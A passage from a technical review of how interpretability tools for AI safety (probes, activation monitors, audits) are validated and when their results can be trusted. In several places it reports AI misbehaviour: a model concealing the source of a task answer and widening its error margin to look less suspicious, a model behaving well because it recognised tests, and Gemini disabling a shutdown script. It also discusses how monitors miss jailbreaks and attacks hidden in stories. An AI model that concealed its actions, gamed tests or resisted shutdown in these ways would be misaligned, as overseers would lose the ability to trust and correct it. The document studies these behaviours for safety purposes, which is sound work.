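where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For s = 0, 1 and 2, the similarity is 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. These points lie almost on a straight line. The fit is worse when one class is rare, when no probe separates the classes well, or when b is just the difference between class averages.

The analyst needs labelled examples from the new data to train b, so this is not a forecast made before the shift. With those labels, they could measure the old probe's AUROC directly or replace that probe with b. The authors suggest finding b without labels but have not tested this.

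Yoo and Skapars made a forecast without target data by having a language model rate which directions in a deception dataset would transfer. They also tried keeping the directions to which the original probe gave the most weight. These probes transferred about as well as the original, so the size of a probe's weights did not predict which directions would transfer.

### Markers for image models

The largest test of using geometry to forecast performance before the data shifts was on image classifiers, not interpretability tools. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) used two markers of how a network's activations for images of one class spread out. One is the effective number of dimensions that each class occupies, and the other falls when the network compresses a class more than it needs to in order to separate it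 from others. In small networks, low values of both went with poor performance on new kinds of image.

The researchers then applied the markers to two versions of each of 20 well-known architectures. The second version always had higher held-out accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset used for training. For each of nine other datasets, the researchers trained a new classifier on each network's activations and recorded which version did better. Both markers pointed to the same version for 14 architectures, which gives 126 comparisons across the nine datasets. The markers were right in 92 of these, or 73%. Choosing the version with higher held-out accuracy was right 37% of the time.

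The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Held-out accuracy always favours the second version, and the markers favoured the first for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the first version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. Eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet, and on the three vision transformers the markers were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

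Which test predicts best also depends on the type of shift. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes and corrupted the images with noise or blurring, held-out accuracy was the best predictor they tested.

### The record of each measure

None of these studies scored selectivity, feature-label scores or circuit faithfulness as forecasts, so their predictive value is unknown. The other measures have the following records:

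| Measure | What it forecast | Where it failed | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Image models on corrupted images; most pairs of code predictors in a new language | Code predictors on a new benchmark; image models on new classes | Many studies, with mixed results |
| Reading directions that the model uses | Which predictors of mistakes survive changes of format or programming language | gpt-oss; new benchmarks; correctness of the program itself | Two studies, mainly of three models |
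| Interchange accuracy | Prediction of mistakes on familiar data, until it nears 1 | gpt-oss, where directions at 0.91 to 0.95 did no better than random ones | The same two studies |
| Effect of an intervention on familiar data | Very little (correlation of 0.24 with the effect on new data) | Missed large effects on new inputs | One study of 270 tiny models |
| Attention patterns on familiar data | Which of two rules a model applies to new inputs | Untested on large models | One study, two artificial tasks |
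| Covariance-adjusted similarity | Transfer of linear probes, very accurately | Rare classes; needs labels from the new data | Two related studies, 24 datasets |
| A language model's rating of directions | Which directions help a deception probe transfer | Closed only a quarter of the gap on deliberate underperformance | One model, one training set |
| Geometric markers | The better of two image models, 73% of the time | Vision transformers; corrupted images | One study, 14 architectures |

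## Setting a validation standard for a safety decision

No measure in the previous section predicted performance under every kind of shift, so no single score can validate a tool for all purposes. The amount of evidence needed depends on how people will use the tool's output and what happens if it is wrong.

### Four uses of a tool

| Use | Most costly error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that sends cases to review | Missing real cases, or flagging more than reviewers can read | Both error rates at the threshold in use, on new sources and real traffic |
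| A lead for an investigator | Accepting a false lead without checking it | Uplift over an investigator without the tool, and a separate check of each lead |
| A causal explanation of an incident | Fixing the wrong cause, so that the incident happens again | Interventions on the incident itself, with matched controls and tests of rival explanations |
| A claim that a model is safe to release | Releasing a model with a flaw that nobody found | The share of comparable flaws that the tool finds, and support from unrelated methods |

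An alarm usually doesn't need causal evidence while conditions are stable. A lead can be wrong most of the time and still save work, as long as it is easy to check, but reporting an unchecked lead as a finding is dangerous. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used their natural-language autoencoder to find leads, then used other methods, such as changing the prompt, to check the findings they published.

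Explaining an incident is harder. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an earlier version of the model that had instructions not to read the database records containing the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, but no concerning feature was active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident.

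That inference depends on features staying inactive, but Tian and colleagues found features that fail to activate on much of the text they should respond to. A stronger test would remove the answer from the database, tell the model it had been removed, and rerun the model from just before the search. If the model wrote the same broad search just as often, even though the search could no longer return the answer, an accident would be the better explanation.

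An intervention can also mislead if the analyst measures only one outcome. In another Mythos transcript, the model searched for login credentials, and the researchers edited a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Weakening the feature reduced the searching, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, but the model more often refused the task as unsafe. An analyst who tried only the stronger setting and didn't count refusals could have concluded that the feature makes the model work more safely.

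### An alarm for one bad case in 10,000

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are malicious, and that an alarm catches 97.4% of them at a 1% false positive rate, like the malicious-prompt probe on clean text. Then

real cases caught = 100 × 0.974 = 97.4

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alarm in 104 is real. If typing errors lower the true positive rate to 85.4%, missed cases rise from about 3 to 15, and reviewers still have nearly as many alarms to read, which takes about 840 hours at five minutes each. Blocking users automatically after an alarm, instead of reviewing it, would turn away almost 10,000 harmless users to stop 97 malicious ones.

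A slower classifier can check the alarms before a person does. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to detect cyberattack requests. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, and it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14.1% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A classifier with these error rates would confirm about 89 of the 97 attacks and leave between 30 and about 1,400 false alarms, depending on which kind of prompt had set off the probe. Harmless security questions are more likely to set it off, so the classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic would understate the number of false alarms left.

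Someone also has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra attack caught. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts had ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. Ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack can still count for much more than a single false alarm. In the example above, one percentage point is about 10,000 false alarms but only one missed attack, so these weights treat a missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same weights would make a missed attack as bad as 10,000 false alarms. A team should do this conversion with its own estimate of how common attacks are before it agrees to a threshold.

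### What a clean result rules out

If a tool misses a share p of cases, the probability that it gets through n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So 300 tests without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%. The usual shortcut is the rule of three:

upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3/n

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Like any held-out score, this limit applies only to cases from the same source as the tests. If 300 tests all come from 20 templates, the upper limit on the miss rate may be as high as 14%.

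A claim that a model is safe to release is harder to support, because an audit that finds nothing has the same result whether the model is sound or the tool can't detect its flaw. Suppose that the auditors initially put the probability of a serious flaw at 10%, and that the audit never reports a flaw that isn't there. After an audit that finds nothing,

probability of a flaw = 0.10 × miss rate / (0.10 × miss rate + 0.90)

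In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motive in at most 15% of attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of having such a flaw, an audit that misses 85% of them and finds nothing lowers that chance only to 8.6%. An audit that catches 95% of them and finds nothing would lower it to 0.6%. Even the weaker audit would show that the model is flawed if it found the flaw and someone confirmed it. Failing to find a problem is therefore the weakest of the kinds of evidence discussed here.

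Repeating the audit may not help, because a tool that can't detect this kind of flaw would fail every time. The 15% comes from a planted flaw, and Szablewski and colleagues found that some ways of planting a flaw make it much easier to detect than others.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a clean test result that was misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The increase shows that the 0% was unreliable, but the rate in real use may not be 8%, since the edit could have changed other things too.

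### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic do

Kramár and colleagues followed much of this advice when they tested their probes for Gemini. They set thresholds on data separate from the final test data and reported each kind of shift separately. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so that a few harmful lines can still stand out in a long document. The researchers trained both probes without long prompts.

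| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a language model hid in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
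| Ordinary coding | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Questions about cybersecurity | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The new design almost solved the problem of long prompts. Training on long prompts directly gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. Attacks hidden in stories remain a serious weakness, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

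Both halves of the table are necessary. One design they rejected caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

They also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's score determines the result when it is very high or very low, and the language model classifies the cases in between, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. This may be the most practical use of an imperfect probe, because the probe has to be reliable only when its score is very high or very low. That reliability needs its own test on new data, since an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model.

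In its system cards, Anthropic uses interpretability mainly for audits. For Mythos Preview, it used a tool that describes activations in words to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. After removing audits that openly mentioned testing, Anthropic found awareness of being tested, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, Anthropic ran the same check on about 2,700 turns of real coding work by its own staff and found unspoken awareness in seven, or 0.3%.

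The control makes it unlikely that the tool flags conversations as tests indiscriminately. But audits contain many shutdown threats and unethical orders, while coding sessions contain few, so the tool could be responding to dramatic content. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. Checking this would require dramatic conversations that nobody had staged.

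Anthropic also built a probe for the same property, but the probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the descriptions. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. Such agreement is useful for choosing cases to read, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods, because both use the same model's activations and could share a confound.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of models but has moved towards work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the causes of incidents. One reason is that reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its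 reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When to validate again

Further training can change what a feature does, as well as how often it is active. For the Mythos system card, Anthropic cut transcripts off just before the model misbehaved. It then had two versions of the model continue them, one from before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) and one from after. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased most with post-training, while deception and destructive actions became modestly less common.

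The researchers then tried to trace these changes to particular features. This was difficult because the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A feature that became more active might also have changed in its effect, so its activity alone could not explain the change in behaviour. In some cases a plain text search of the training data was more informative, because it found examples that had reinforced the behaviour.

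The result of an intervention on one version of a model is therefore only a hypothesis about the next version. The same card also reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness made it modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic ran that experiment on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so it would need to be repeated on the released version to support a claim about that version.

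A change in how people use a model can reduce a probe's accuracy as much as switching to a new model. The linear probe in the table above would have missed nearly all attacks if customers had begun pasting in whole code repositories.

A jump in false alarms is easy to notice in use, but a fall in the true positive rate is almost invisible. After a model update like the worst one that Shire and Kim tested, an operator with a million conversations would get about 150,000 alarms instead of 10,000. If the true positive rate drops from 97.4% to 85.4%, only 12 alarms disappear out of about 10,100, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 100. To notice the drop, the operator has to send test attacks through the system. With 300 newly written attacks, the expected number of misses would rise from about 8 to 44.

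| Change | What may fail | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the same model | Threshold, and the causal effects of features | Reset the threshold on fresh harmless traffic, run new test attacks, and repeat any interventions that a claim depends on |
| New model version | Everything, including the layer chosen | Repeat the whole validation |
| New users, languages or products | Both error rates | Test on data from the new source before launch |
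| Training that penalises what the tool detects | The signal itself | Stop relying on the tool until it passes tests on cases found by other means |

Evaluators also need to repeat the baseline comparison on each new model. On the two models in the CHIVE test, current tools added nothing beyond what reading the transcript provided. Tools that read activations may start to help if a model like the ones Lindsey describes leaves less of its reasoning in the transcript.

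### Practical results or a verified mechanism

Researchers disagree about whether an interpretability tool only needs to perform well on practical tasks or also needs a verified account of the mechanism it is supposed to reveal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team argued for practical tasks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a real safety goal. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers more confident of reaching that goal.

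The argument draws on the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 trying to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, but could not tell how much error was acceptable for any purpose. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would generalise better because the features were interpretable, but found that this was largely false.

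They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They therefore obtained causal evidence about an alarming behaviour without reading any activations.

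*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard selects for the wrong work. Interpretability takes more effort than methods that use only inputs and outputs, so if both face the same test, projects will survive by beating the baseline rather than by explaining the model. It argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. It says natural-language autoencoders fail at both, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues more broadly that scientists can rarely say in advance what a breakthrough will be good for. The team accepts that this might be true and thinks some of the field should keep doing basic research.

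These objections are mostly about which research to fund. Deciding whether to rely on a finished tool is a narrower problem, and when the tool is an alarm, the pragmatic side has the better case. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* does not count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a black-box classifier, because that use doesn't draw on human understanding of the model. Such a probe needs the same tests as any other classifier.

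Verifying a tool's mechanism matters more when the proxy task may differ from the real problem. The DeepMind team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It passes its benchmark but fails on strategic deception. Someone who knew that it worked by detecting admissions could predict that failure without any examples of strategic deception. But a partly correct account of a mechanism can give false confidence. Predictors built on directions that the model uses lost their advantage on some new benchmarks, so tools still need testing on new data even when their mechanism is known.

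Nobody can yet meet either standard for a claim that a model is safe to release. The proxy tasks use planted flaws or current models, and nobody has verified a mechanism that explains a whole model's motives. Interpretability can still give reasons to delay a release, because a confirmed problem matters even if the tool that led to it is unreliable.

### A one-page protocol

The team should fill in this page before it sees the final test results. The example is for an alarm, and its numbers are illustrative.

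| Item | What to write down | Example: an alarm for cyberattack requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that a test could prove wrong | The alarm catches at least 90% of attacks from every source tested |
| Intended use | What happens after an alarm, and what each kind of error costs | A reviewer reads each flagged conversation, and the alarm never blocks anyone by itself |
| Baseline | The best available method without the tool | A word-count classifier, and a language model that reads the prompt |
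| Shifts | Each way that real use may differ from the training data, with a separate test set | Long documents, several turns, typing errors, other languages, new jailbreaks |
| Interventions | The effect that the claim predicts, with matched controls, or the reason why none is needed | None, because the alarm only detects and nobody will use it to edit or train the model |
| Threshold | Its value, the data used to set it, and the false alarms allowed | Set to flag 0.5% of last month's harmless traffic, then frozen |
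| Withdrawal | Results that would end or suspend use | Fewer than 85% of 300 new test attacks caught, or twice the usual number of alarms for a week |

The sample must be large enough to support the claim. With 300 independent attacks from one source, the alarm must catch about 280 to show with 95% confidence that its true detection rate for that source is above 90%.

When a finding is used as a lead, the baseline is the most important row, and the page should name who will check each lead and how. An explanation of an incident depends on the interventions, and the withdrawal row should describe a result that would favour a different cause. For a release decision, the claim should state which flaws the audit could have found and how often it finds them when they are present. If someone later finds a flaw of a kind the audit should have caught, the team should withdraw the claim and review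 every other release that relied on the same audit.
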